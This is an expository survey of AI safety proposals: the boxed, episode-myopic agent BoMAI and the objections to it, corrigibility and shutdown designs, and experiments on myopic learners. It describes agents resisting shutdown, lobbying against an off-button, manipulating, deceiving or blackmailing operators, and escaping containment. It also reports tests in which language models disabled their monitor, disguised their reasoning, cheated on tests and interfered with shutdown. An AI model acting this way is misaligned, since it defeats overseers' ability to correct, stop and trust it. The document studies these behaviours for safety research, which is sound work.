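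Before each episode, BoMAI selects the world-model that it considers most probable given everything it has observed. Call this model *ν*. It then chooses the policy π that maximises

V(π) = E(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ | π, *ν*),

where *r*ⱼ is the reward at step *j* of the current episode. Rewards from other episodes don't appear in the sum.

BoMAI sometimes lets a second person, the mentor, choose its actions for a whole episode. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more from it. In the forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen (2019) explains that the agent doesn't explore by itself because the exploration methods he had considered would make it try killing everyone to check that this didn't earn a bonus.

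The paper proves that the probability of BoMAI calling the mentor falls towards zero, and that its expected reward eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would get, to within an arbitrarily small shortfall. These results require BoMAI to give some prior probability to the true description of its environment and to the mentor's actual policy.

### Why outside power is useless to it

The argument for safety has four steps:

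1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise the current episode's reward.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then, it has already received all of that episode's rewards.
4. Affecting the outside world therefore can't help it to get more reward in the current episode.

In the four-node diagram, the walls remove the arrow from decision to outside during the episode. Afterwards the operator leaves with whatever BoMAI has told him, so its decisions then affect the outside, but the outside can no longer affect the rewards BoMAI has already received. There is never a complete path from BoMAI's decision through the outside to its utility, so it has no instrumental control incentive on the outside.

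This containment is weaker than a permanent seal because the room only has to hold until the rewards are final. After that, safety depends on the agent's local goal.

### Removing one part at a time

Suppose honest work earns BoMAI a reward of 60 per episode. It could instead spend the first episode persuading the operator to appoint a more generous successor, which would earn 50 in that episode and 100 in every later one. Over ten episodes, honest work earns 600, while persuasion earns 50 + 9 × 100 = 950. An agent that maximised the ten-episode total would choose persuasion, even if the room worked perfectly. BoMAI maximises only the current episode's reward, so it chooses honest work, which earns 60 rather than 50.

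Suppose BoMAI is still myopic but its computer has an internet connection. It can spend 20 steps, for no reward, hiring someone to break into the reward system and enter a reward of 1 at each of the remaining 80 steps. This earns a total reward of 80 within the same episode, so the myopic agent prefers it to honest work.

It also matters that the episode ends when the door opens. Otherwise, the operator could go out, do something for BoMAI and come back while rewards still counted. Fixing the remaining rewards at 0 prevents anything outside from changing them. Fixing them at 1 would do this too, but it would give BoMAI a reason to drive the operator out immediately.

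With all the parts in place, BoMAI has no reason to seek or avoid power outside the box. If appointing the generous successor also earned 60 in the current episode, the two plans would tie, and the algorithm would choose between them arbitrarily.

### The reward as given and the reward as stored

The four-step argument describes how the room actually works, but BoMAI chooses its actions using a learned world-model. The argument can therefore be relied on to keep people safe only if that model matches its description of the room.

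Accuracy is not enough to ensure this. When the operator enters a reward, the computer stores it in a memory cell. One world-model might predict the reward the operator enters, while another might predict the number in the cell. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both models fit everything BoMAI has observed.

But they recommend different plans. According to the second model, BoMAI could trick the operator into starting a process after he leaves that eventually changes the cell. The current episode would then count as perfect, so BoMAI would have a reason to influence the outside world.

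The causal diagram of the real room contains no such route. Cohen and colleagues conclude that "nice" properties of a causal influence diagram don't guarantee that an agent in that situation will behave nicely. The reward in the agent's learned model may not be what the people who drew the diagram took the reward to be.

A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* described another model of this kind. BoMAI, believing it was probably in one of the copies, might write something that led people to run many copies of episode 117, most of them with high rewards. Cohen replied that this has the same form as the memory-cell plan, because somebody would have to leave the room to make the copies. He added that BoMAI would reject the model if two copies ever received different observations or rewards.

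### A price on memory

Since observations may never distinguish the two memory-cell models, the prior has to give more weight to the right one. Cohen and colleagues do this by assigning lower prior probability to models that use more memory.

BoMAI's world-models are Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. During an episode, each machine reads BoMAI's actions and outputs observations and rewards, using a working tape with only *ℓ* cells. Between episodes, it can use an unlimited tape but can't output anything. A machine's prior probability depends on which machine it is and is proportional to β^*ℓ*, where β is between 0 and 1.

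A model of the reward as given can treat the outside world as unchanging during the episode, simulating only the room, and compute what has happened elsewhere once the episode is over. A model of the reward as stored must output the same rewards before the episode ends, so it has to predict what the operator will do after leaving and how this will affect the memory cell. That should take more space on the short tape.

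If β is 1/2 and the second model needs 20 extra cells, it starts out about a million times less probable than the first, other things being equal. BoMAI can still model the outside world and use that information to answer questions. The prior only discourages models in which the outside world changes during an episode in ways that affect the reward.

### Benign models and the theorem

A Turing machine's tapes have no labels showing what they represent, so the paper defines what it means for a world-model to model something in the real world. A feature is any real-world quantity with a value between 0 and 1, such as the operator's reward or the contents of the memory cell. A world-model models a feature if, for every sequence of actions, the rewards it predicts have the same probabilities as the feature's real values.

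A world-model is benign if it models a feature whose value in an episode doesn't depend on anything in the outside world that BoMAI's actions have affected during that episode. "Benign" describes only this causal structure, so it doesn't imply that the agent's advice is good or even harmless.

The proof relies on the Space Requirements Assumption, which states that if a model predicts the results of BoMAI's own policy almost perfectly but isn't benign, it uses more space during an episode than the true model.

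The Eventual Benignity theorem is then

lim as β → 0 of P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI's chosen model is always benign) = 1.

So for any probability short of certainty, a small enough β achieves it. The proof combines the assumption with two facts about learning.

The first is that BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes as accurate as the assumption requires. This follows from an earlier theorem by Hutter about Bayesian prediction.

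The second is that, with probability close to 1, a small β eventually rules out models that use more space than the true one. To show this, the paper combines all the larger models into one. The probability that this combined model infinitely often fits the observations at least *c* times as well as the true model is at most 1/*c*. If β is small enough to make the true model more than 1,000 times as probable as the combined model at the start, the chance that BoMAI will keep returning to larger models forever is less than 1 in 1,000.

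Suppose BoMAI has reached this stage and chooses a model that isn't benign. The model must be accurate, so by the assumption it uses more space than the true model. But BoMAI no longer chooses models that use more space than the true one, so this is a contradiction.

The proof depends on the room through the assumption. If the agent could influence its rewards through the outside during an episode, the true model would generally not be benign. The assumption would then require the true model to use more space than itself, which is impossible. If the room leaks, the theorem therefore loses its basis, even if the learning algorithm works perfectly. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

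### Evidence from ten simulated tasks

A model of a room and the world around it plausibly needs more memory than a model of the room alone. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the OpenAI Gym Leaderboard, a public list of programs for simulated control tasks. For each task, they considered the programs that used neural networks and performed better than the median, and selected the one whose widest hidden layer had the fewest units. They used this width as a rough measure of memory, and measured the size of a task by how many numbers describe its state.

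The resulting ten tasks had between 2 and 24 such numbers, and larger tasks generally had greater widths. For example, a pendulum task with 3 numbers needed a width of 8, while two walking tasks with 24 numbers had widths of 400 and 1,600.

The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is weak. The two walking tasks are the same size by this measure, but one network is four times as wide as the other, so width must depend on something besides size. A programmer may also choose a wider network than the task needs. More importantly, the assumption compares a system with a larger system that contains it, while the evidence comes from ten separate tasks. The researchers name this comparison as the next step, but had found no existing data on it. They present the exercise as a sign that people can test the assumption, and don't claim to have settled whether it is true.

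### Before the limit

The theorem doesn't give the number of episodes BoMAI needs before its models are always benign, or how small β has to be. Lowering β may also increase the number of episodes needed. Suppose an accurate model needs 1,000 more cells than a crude one. With β = 1/2, BoMAI needs about 1,000 bits of evidence to overcome the difference in their priors. With β = 1/16, it needs about 4,000. A smaller β makes it more certain that BoMAI will eventually be safe, but may also make it rely on crude models for longer, and the assumption doesn't cover crude models.

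Cohen and colleagues offer an informal argument about this early period. BoMAI should quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, especially if the mentor demonstrates it. Because BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, it should learn about the door long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans outside. Cohen writes in his post that he suspects the agent would be unambitious for its whole life.

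It is useful for the agent to learn that it will get no further rewards after the door opens, but this doesn't rule out the memory-cell model. The agent could still think that somebody could change the record of its earlier rewards.

*How BoMAI Might fail*, a critical post about the paper, describes a thought experiment in which a magic angel stops every attempted takeover at the moment the episode ends. BoMAI would learn from its failures that these plans don't work, so the angel would have to intervene only a finite number of times. In reality there is no angel, so the first attempt might succeed.

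In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the special treatment of memory might be unnecessary for a result about the limit. A mistaken model loses probability whenever its prediction differs from the true model's, so an agent can act on the mistake only finitely many times. Cohen answered that he wanted a proof that didn't depend on the agent trying dangerous things and learning from them. Christiano was not convinced that the proof achieved this, because many other things could cause the same trouble as memory, and the proof avoided those only by going to the limit. They were discussing an earlier draft, which penalised slow models instead of models that use a lot of space, but the published theorem is also about the limit.

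Commenters on that draft suggested that a short program that predicts BoMAI's observations might work by simulating a universe whose inhabitants make the predictions. Those inhabitants could predict accurately until BoMAI relied on them, then change their predictions to influence our world. Cohen conceded the point. He estimated perhaps a one in five chance that such models would dominate at some finite time, which he considered very high. He later replaced the prior, but the published theorem still guarantees nothing about any particular finite time.

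Nobody could run BoMAI as the paper defines it, because it has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. The researchers call it "wildly intractable", but they hope its safety features will carry over to practical systems, as the minimax method of searching a game came before AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. Cohen accepts that each approximation would have to be checked separately, because it could bring back the incentives that the original design removes.

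### Incentives inside the room

BoMAI still has an incentive to influence the operator, who decides its reward. In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai imagined the operator asking BoMAI whether some symptoms need emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, BoMAI will say no, because otherwise the operator will leave and its remaining rewards will be 0.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operator asks at step 10 of a 100-step episode, having given the full reward of one point at every step so far. If BoMAI tells the truth, it ends with 10 points. If it reassures him with a lie and then earns half a point for each of 90 more steps of mediocre conversation, it ends with about 55. The rule that protects the outside world therefore gives BoMAI a reason to keep a sick operator in the room. Dai suggested that the operator could instead, at any time, enter one reward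 for the whole episode, so that BoMAI would gain nothing by delaying him. Cohen agreed that the operator could give a single reward and end the episode with it.

BoMAI also has a reason to give convincing answers, but it has a reason to give correct ones only as far as the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues don't regard deception as an existential danger, so they expect that people can fix it by trial and error. If a proposal turned out to be wrong, a better-informed team could go in with the next proposal and ask BoMAI for the best argument against it. Dai objected that BoMAI would also design this argument to convince, so the team would need a counter-argument, and so on through an enormous tree of arguments. Christiano worried that people who relied on answers that merely looked good would soon fall behind competitors with less restricted AI advisers.

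The paper treats blackmail as more serious. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward, and it would have no reason to cancel the threat afterwards, because it doesn't care what happens outside. Cohen and colleagues reply that it could carry out a threat only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing when he left. They also doubt that threatening a catastrophe would be its most credible option. The first reply depends on the operator's judgement still being sound when he leaves, which is less certain if BoMAI has spent the episode trying to influence it.

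### What the operator carries out

Dai thought that BoMAI might talk the operator into a worldview that called for generous rewards, or give him answers so impressive that he wanted to share them. Dai put the probability at more than 90% that a method of this kind, or something like hypnosis, would be BoMAI's best strategy if it had enough time and space to write. The operator might then spread the ideas after he left, although BoMAI would gain nothing from this. *How BoMAI Might fail* gives the example of a very convincing argument that humans should do whatever AIs want.

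This would be by-product harm, which the theorem does not rule out. BoMAI can have a benign world-model and still design an idea that endangers everyone the operator meets.

Cohen replied that extreme outcomes are unlikely unless something is trying to bring them about. He argued that BoMAI might make an operator devoted to it, but would have no reason to give the operator the skills to take over the world. Dai was thinking more of persuasive, mistaken ideas that permanently limited what humanity could achieve than of a takeover. Cohen doubted that even Christianity had spread widely enough, or harmed humanity's prospects enough, to count as an example.

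Cohen also suggested dividing the room in two, so that a second person could watch the operator for signs of hypnosis and end the episode. If this failed, the designers could improve it and try again. Dai argued that repeated attempts were risky. If some forms of manipulation are catastrophic, designers who keep blocking the latest form and restarting the agent are more likely to encounter a catastrophic one than designers who abandon the project at the first sign of trouble. Cohen and Dai didn't reach agreement, but Cohen accepted Dai's objection to calling the agent "benign" and replaced the word with "unambitious" in the paper's title.

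### Whether the walls matter

*How BoMAI Might fail* also describes ways BoMAI might get through the walls of its box. BoMAI might control its cooling fans so precisely that their vibrations loosened a soldered connection to a pressure sensor. It could then encourage the operator to smash the glass, which would no longer trigger the explosives. It might also use its hardware to turn a bacterium on a chip into a tiny machine that tunnels out. These scenarios are speculative, and the post doesn't estimate how likely they are, but each would get around a barrier that the paper treats as secure.

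A commenter asked why BoMAI would want to break out, arguing that reinforcement learning strengthens habits that earned reward in training and that breaking out had never earned any. The post's author answered that trying to "increase the current in this wire of the reward circuit" would also have earned reward in training. The author added that if the agent does not want to get out, a cardboard box should hold it as well as concrete and a vacuum.

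But BoMAI would benefit from a way out that works before the episode ends, as in the internet connection example, so replacing the concrete with cardboard would bring back part of the incentive to get out. The commenter's point about habits applies more to trained systems than to BoMAI, which explicitly searches for the policy with the highest expected reward.

A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* suggested a different reason the design might be safe. BoMAI would never do anything harder than manipulating its operator, because that would already earn it full reward. On this view, making the operator harder to manipulate would make some other escape more attractive. Cohen disagreed, saying that BoMAI has no goals outside the box "if and only if the box is secure". This holds for the proof, but the commenter is right that if the box is not quite secure, what BoMAI can earn inside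 it affects how much it would gain by trying to leave.

### The 2021 version

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) keeps the room, the objective and the main theorem, but changes how space is measured. A Turing machine can store information in its internal states as well as on its tape. The 2019 measure did not count these states, so a model could use extra ones to keep track of the outside world without increasing its measured space. The new measure is *ℓ* + log₂ *S*, where *S* is the number of states, so doubling the states increases it by as much as adding one tape cell. The paper also specifies the rest of the prior and proves that it has finite entropy, which the results about BoMAI's intelligence require. The evidence from the ten tasks is the same.

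The new version also describes two variants that aim for correct answers. One is based on AI debate, an earlier proposal in which two AIs argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question and a human judge decides. In an ordinary debate, each AI would have a reason to gain power in the outside world and use it to win. Cohen and colleagues put both AIs in the sealed room with the judge, and both lose if the door opens early.

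Dai had asked about a similar idea in the comments on Cohen's post. A losing AI could claim that its opponent was manipulating the judge and that the judge should stop reading. Cohen suggested that the judge might then stop and give the accuser a 25% chance of winning. Dai pointed out that this would make manipulation a good strategy, because it would win 75% of the time even when the other AI exposed it. Cohen's answer relied on the premise that exposing a manipulation is easier than carrying one out, and neither of them knew how to test this without putting a person in the room.

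In the other variant, BoMAI tries to help the operator make accurate predictions. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters the probability *q* that it will happen. BoMAI's score is log *q* if the event happens and log(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 90% scores about −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't, so misleading the operator lowers BoMAI's score.

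The score depends on events outside the room, which could give BoMAI a reason to make the forecasts come true. The designers prevent this by having BoMAI predict the record of outcomes as a sequence that its actions can't affect. BoMAI can still affect the operator's forecast, so the variant keeps the room. Cohen and colleagues warn that without the room, BoMAI would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster.

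## Shutdown and correction: what each property contributes

BoMAI has no interest in the world outside its room, but it has a reason to keep its operator inside, because opening the door ends the episode and its rewards. Other agents with local goals can also have a reason to resist overseers outside their domain, even if they have no interest in the outside, because being shut down changes what happens inside.

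### What a stop costs the agent

Suppose an agent with a local goal has a task that is worth 100 to it if it finishes and 40 if its overseers stop it partway. There is a one in two chance that they will. The agent can prevent the stop at a cost of 5. If it does nothing, its expected utility is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70. If it prevents the stop, it gets 100 − 5 = 95. Prevention therefore gains it

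0.5 × (100 − 40) − 5 = 25.

All these values come from the task, so the agent doesn't need to value its own survival or care what its overseers think of it. If only the chance of a stop changes, prevention is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 1/12.

Containment keeps the agent from preventing shutdown but doesn't remove its reason to try. If a fault in the barrier gave the agent a way to prevent shutdown that worked with probability *q*, its expected gain from trying would be 30*q* − 5, so it would try whenever *q* was above 1/6. To remove the reason, designers have to make the agent's payoff independent of whether it is shut down. If it gets 100 either way, trying to prevent shutdown only loses it 5 units.

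| Arrangement | Allow the stop | Prevent the stop | Gain from prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local goal only | 70 | 95 | 25 |
| Local goal and containment | 70 | Not possible | None available |
| Pay-off independent of the stop | 100 | 95 | −5 |

Isolating the domain would also remove the agent's incentive to interfere with shutdown, but then nobody outside could stop the agent. The incentive exists because people outside can affect what happens inside the domain, and overseers need that same ability to shut the agent down.

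A goal that is local in time avoids this difficulty if overseers shut the agent down between episodes. An agent that cares only about the current episode loses nothing at that point. Overseers can still expect it to resist shutdown during an episode.

As with escape attempts, a local goal makes resistance less attractive only if little is at stake in the domain. The agent in the example would sacrifice up to 30 units to prevent the stop, while an agent that expected to lose 10,000 units' worth of forest would sacrifice up to 5,000.

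In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) discusses a more general result by Elliott Thornley. The result is that, under six assumptions about how an agent chooses, the agent will try to prevent its shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen without shutdown, and try to cause its shutdown if it prefers being shut down. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the shutdown button, not about the interference itself.

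Thorstad objects that this leaves out what the agent learns from a request to shut down. The request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes also has a reason to respect it. For example, Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to.

This is a reasonable objection for agents that give weight to people's welfare or wishes. It doesn't apply to an agent with a strictly local goal, because that agent gives no weight to a disaster outside its domain or to obeying the request. A local goal can therefore remove one reason for an agent to cooperate.

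According to Thorstad, some language models working on narrow tasks interfered with their own shutdown in 2025 tests, but DeepMind researchers found that clearer instructions stopped three leading models from doing so.

### Holtman's correction term

To make the agent's pay-off the same whether or not it is stopped, designers must compensate it exactly for the stop. In the example, they could do this by giving it an extra 60 units whenever its overseers stop it. If they gave it 80, a stop would be worth 120 units, 20 more than no stop, and the agent would gain 0.5 × 20 − 5 = 5 units by giving up 5 to make the stop certain.

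*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) describes a way for the agent to calculate the balance itself. An agent is corrigible if it doesn't resist when authorised people change its goal or switch it off. Holtman's "corrigibility layer" is an addition to the agent's reward function meant to make the agent corrigible, whatever its original goal.

The paper's example is a simulated car factory. At each step the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car earns it 2 points until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 after that. An electric car always earns 1. If nobody interferes, people press the button at the end of the sixth step. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

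Without the layer, the agent delayed the button press whenever it could. If its lobbying was effective enough, the press never came during the factory's 25 steps. Holtman varied how many points each electric car earned after the press. At 1.5 points the agent lobbied for delay, at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press, and at exactly 2 it didn't lobby. But designers would have to know the right value before starting the agent, because if people chose it later, the agent could lobby them about that too.

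The layer instead adds a correction to the agent's reward at the moment of the press:

correction = V_N − V_S.

V_N is the value the agent would expect if it continued with its normal goal, and V_S is the value it would expect from following the new goal. Adding the correction V_N − V_S makes the press worth V_S + (V_N − V_S) = V_N, which is what the agent would have expected without the press. In the earlier example, the correction is 100 − 40 = 60. With this correction, the factory agent stopped lobbying at every level of lobbying power shown.

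The layer relies on neither a local goal nor containment. The agent can have any goal and wide access to the world, because the correction removes its stake in when the button is pressed. It usually also has a reason to protect its reward function, including the correction, from later changes.

The main objection is that a small incentive can override the agent's indifference. In the simulation, the agent disabled or pressed the button when doing so increased car production by 1% for one step. Holtman replies that designers can make interference difficult, for example by having a remote centre send regular signed messages that permit the agent to continue. People would stop the agent by ending the messages, and the agent could prevent this only by obtaining the centre's secret key. The barrier has to make tampering a net loss for the agent, but it doesn't have to contain the agent.

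The correction can also create an incentive for what Holtman calls "virtual self-sabotage". Because the formula subtracts V_S, the agent can increase the correction by making V_S smaller. V_S is calculated for an imagined agent whose reward function contains only the new goal, while the real agent's reward function still includes the correction after the press. The real agent could therefore build a device that slows production only when it detects the simpler function.

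The device would never act on the real agent, but it would lower V_S. If V_S fell from 40 to 10, the correction would rise from 60 to 90. The real agent could still earn 40 after the stop, so the stop would be worth 130 to it, and it would want to be stopped sooner. In the simulation, the agent built such a device and lobbied for the button to be pressed earlier. Holtman's revised formula uses a hypothetical agent that follows the new goal but has the same stored reward function as the real one, so the device cannot tell them apart.

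Holtman proves that the layer works under conditions that a hostile environment could violate. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its correction. The agent refuses an offer of four cars but accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 points for changing its reward function, it refuses until the offer reaches about 5,000 cars, but a penalty that large could lead a real agent to devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from unlikely accidents.

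Indifference also makes the agent prepare badly for the button press. Just before the press, the factory agent may pause work to improve a petrol production line that it will never use. It also won't give up even one car to protect the equipment it needs for making electric cars later. Holtman fixes the equipment problem with a further penalty that applies if the new goal would become too hard to achieve.

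### Free refusal and a reward for accepting

Rewarding or punishing an agent's response to a shutdown request can make its behaviour worse. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a tile to reach a target. The tile sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables these requests. By default, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses any shutdown request. If its designers forbid refusal, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for accepting, it goes back over the tile to trigger a request.

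Hudson's method changes the agent's goal in three steps:

1. The designers let the agent refuse any update to its goal at no cost. Each action *a* now has two versions, *a*₀, which refuses updates, and *a*₁, which accepts them.
2. They reward both versions according to the long-run value that *a*₀ would have under the original goal.
3. They add a small bonus δ for choosing *a*₁.

The reward for accepting is *Q*(*s*, *a*₀) + δ, where *Q*(*s*, *a*₀) is the expected long-run value of taking action *a*₀ in state *s*. The agent maximises only the reward for its current choice and receives it before the action takes place, so a later shutdown can't reduce that reward.

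In the earlier example, doing the task and refusing any stop is worth 100. Paying to prevent the stop lowers this to 95 and achieves nothing, because the agent can already refuse for free. With a bonus of 1 for accepting a stop, the same two options are worth 101 and 96 if the agent accepts instead of refusing. The agent's best choice is therefore to do the task and accept.

The method relies on a goal that is local in time, but not on containment. The agent is myopic, although the *Q* in its reward is a forecast that can extend far into the future and cover the whole world. If the original goal is to increase the Earth's forest cover, the transformed agent will buy the same land as before, but it will let people correct it.

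Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and does not reduce the agent's performance before an update request. The proof requires that the original goal places no value on its own preservation. The performance result also assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has.

An experiment with three language models shows that a model can accept correction and still behave badly. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. They knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When their goal was to pass the tests and they knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73% of cases on average. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. But they cheated in 92% of cases, compared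 with 87% under the original goal.

The prompt described the transformed goal to the models, so the result concerns how the models follow instructions. Hudson expects training to instil the goal more robustly, but leaves testing this to further experiments. Hudson did use training in simple simulated worlds, where the method produced the intended response to shutdown requests far more often than the alternatives did.

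The danger is that designers give the agent a reliable way to refuse correction, which it has every reason to use if it learns the original goal by mistake. Hudson responds that training rewards acceptance more than refusal from the beginning and never rewards the agent for giving something up to avoid an update, but admits that nobody can be certain what training does inside a neural network. The designers must also ensure that the agent has to give up at least a little to block an update in any other way, as with Holtman's button. Hudson acknowledges that an agent could still do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop, or block an update by accident, and suggests combining the method with incentives for cautious behaviour.

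### An agent that wants to shut down

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes an AI whose only final goal is its own shutdown. People would get useful work from it by blocking its access to its off switch until it has done what they asked.

In one version, the AI is a robot in a locked room, and there is a clearly marked shutdown button in the room beyond the door. As long as the robot can't get out, its best way to reach the button is to do its work. If it gets out, it presses the button. Another version keeps the button in a safe with a cryptographic lock, so an AI that learns to hack will use that ability to shut itself down.

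This design combines containment with a local goal, which concerns only whether this AI is still running. The room keeps the AI working, but the design also covers the case where the room fails. A garden AI that escaped could keep finding resources to improve its garden, whereas this AI can achieve everything it wants by pressing a button.

An AI whose goal is to make a thousand paperclips might keep checking its count or making spares in case it had made a mistake. An AI that has shut down can't do this, though it might take precautions beforehand. Goldstein and Robinson argue that trying to disempower humanity first would usually be less reliable than pressing the shutdown button, since people might fight back.

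The main objection to giving an AI the goal of being shut down comes from Nate Soares and colleagues, who argued in a 2015 paper on corrigibility that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down. It might also annoy or frighten them until they did. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people could shut it down, learn from the failure and redesign its surroundings. If an AI meant to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures instead, its designers could respond with a "slow shutdown", leaving it enough computing power to keep running but too little to cause trouble, so misbehaving would delay the shutdown it wants.

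This works if the first attempts at manipulation do little harm. It is less reassuring if the AI can cause a disaster to get attention. Goldstein and Robinson accept that suitable surroundings may be impossible to design for a superintelligence. The AI could also learn a slightly different goal. If it wanted to press the button but didn't care about shutting down, it would have a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it.

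Willingness to shut down is also different from willingness to accept correction. Goldstein and Robinson point out that their AI may resist people who try to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. Designers who want to give the AI a new goal might have to let it shut down and then build a different AI with that goal.

### A button between two sandboxes

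*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops this idea with two sandboxes, one inside the other. The AI starts in the inner one, and a simple, fast shutdown button is just outside it. The outer sandbox is as strong as its builders can make it. The AI's main goal is to shut down quickly by pressing the button, without affecting much else. If it can't, it pursues its secondary goal of helping people through a restricted channel, such as text messages.

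The inner sandbox is deliberately weak. Any ability that would worry the builders should give the AI an easy way to the button. For example, they could set up a public website that opens the inner sandbox, or shuts the AI down, as soon as anyone visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted internet access, or could persuade a person to visit the site, could then shut down at once. The builders could also add puzzles about what other people are thinking, as long as these were easier than manipulating someone.

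The design relies mainly on containment and the shutdown goal. The secondary goal doesn't have to be local, although Conitzer recommends using other methods to make it as safe as possible. The outer sandbox can't contain the AI completely, because people read and act on the AI's messages.

Conitzer sets out four assumptions under which developers would never create a dangerous AI:

- Every dangerous set of abilities includes a lesser set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
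- Developers test an AI that can escape but isn't yet dangerous before they try anything more powerful.
- That AI immediately escapes and presses the button.
- The developers then stop building more powerful AIs.

The argument is that before developers could build a dangerous AI, they would have tested a weaker one that pressed the button, and would then have stopped development.

Suppose, using invented scores, that an AI can reach the button at an ability level of 40 and becomes dangerous at 70. If developers build models at 30, 50 and 65, the one at 50 gives a warning. If they go straight from 30 to 75, the first model that can reach the button is already dangerous. It might still press the button, but the argument no longer guarantees that nobody will create a dangerous AI.

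The assumption about escape may be the hardest to satisfy, since the builders have to think of every dangerous ability in advance. Conitzer replies that an incomplete list could still help, because an AI might develop a listed ability before one the builders missed, and shut down in time. Conitzer also presents the button as an addition to other safety methods and doesn't claim that it makes an advanced AI safe by itself.

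The button may also cause problems when it works as intended. An AI that people depend on for essential services might suddenly learn how to escape the inner sandbox because of a new discovery, and the resulting shutdown would stop those services. Conitzer suggests using puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves, so that a shutdown is more likely to come early.

Developers who lose a useful AI this way will be tempted to restart it with a stronger inner sandbox. If they keep doing so without finding out how it escaped, they may eventually make the button so hard to reach that an AI can do serious harm before it can press it.

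## Experiments on agents with narrow objectives

Conitzer's design works only if the AI wants to press its button, and the BoMAI proof holds only if the agent maximises one episode's reward and nothing else. In theory, designers give an agent such a goal by writing it down, but developers of learning systems choose a reward and a training procedure, then have to infer the trained system's goal from its behaviour. A reward that depends only on the domain may still produce an agent that acts on the world outside it. Researchers have studied this in experiments where they chose the objective, the barrier or both.

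### Myopic learners that invested in the future

A myopic agent is a simple test case because its domain is only the current step. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained learners to maximize only immediate reward and tested whether they gave up some of it to improve their situation later.

"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" studies changes that a learner causes in its own future data. For example, a news site's recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its readers like, or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner wouldn't pick up the rewarded behaviour more often than chance, however much capacity and training it had, and revealed if it would. The behaviour improves the learner's performance in both cases, but the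 training procedure can determine whether the learner discovers this.

A learner might also miss an incentive because the problem is too hard, so the researchers built very simple environments. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
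| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but it lowers the reward at the next step by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −1/2. An agent whose objective covers only the current step should defect. Since there is no barrier between one step and the next, only the agent's objective can keep it from giving up reward now to get more later.

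A standard learning algorithm that counted only the current reward almost always learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still counted only its current reward, but large populations often learned to cooperate. Shorter intervals made this more likely.

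Selection can produce this result even if no learner takes the next step into account. Suppose nine learners defect and earn −1/2 each, while a tenth happens to cooperate and earns 0. The procedure replaces one of the others with a copy of the tenth, so cooperation spreads. Developers do something similar by hand when they train several versions of a system and keep the one with the best long-run results.

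Populations sometimes cooperated even when the interval was a single step, so selection over a longer period can't fully explain the cooperation. The researchers suspected that correlation also contributed. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so cooperation tends to occur alongside the higher rewards that earlier cooperation produced.

They tested this without a population, using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. If both previous choices were equally common, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. If the agent repeated each action three times out of four, both averages would be −1/4, and the estimates would no longer favour defecting. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Its training counted only immediate reward, and it cooperated because its estimates treated a correlation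 between actions and rewards as an effect of the actions, though an observer might conclude that it valued its future.

Another test was to predict two random numbers, both with an average of 0. Predicting more than 0.5 for the second number made the first one perfectly predictable at the next step. But that prediction also raised the expected squared error on the second number from 1 to more than 1.25, so a myopic learner should have predicted 0 for both. Large populations often learned to make the worse prediction and benefit from it later.

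Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, in which learners take turns in separate copies of the environment. When an action has a delayed benefit, a different learner is there to receive it. This is a form of isolation, because a learner's actions still change its surroundings but those changes don't later affect the learner. In most settings, the remedy reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the standard algorithm. With ten learners and intervals of one step, agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

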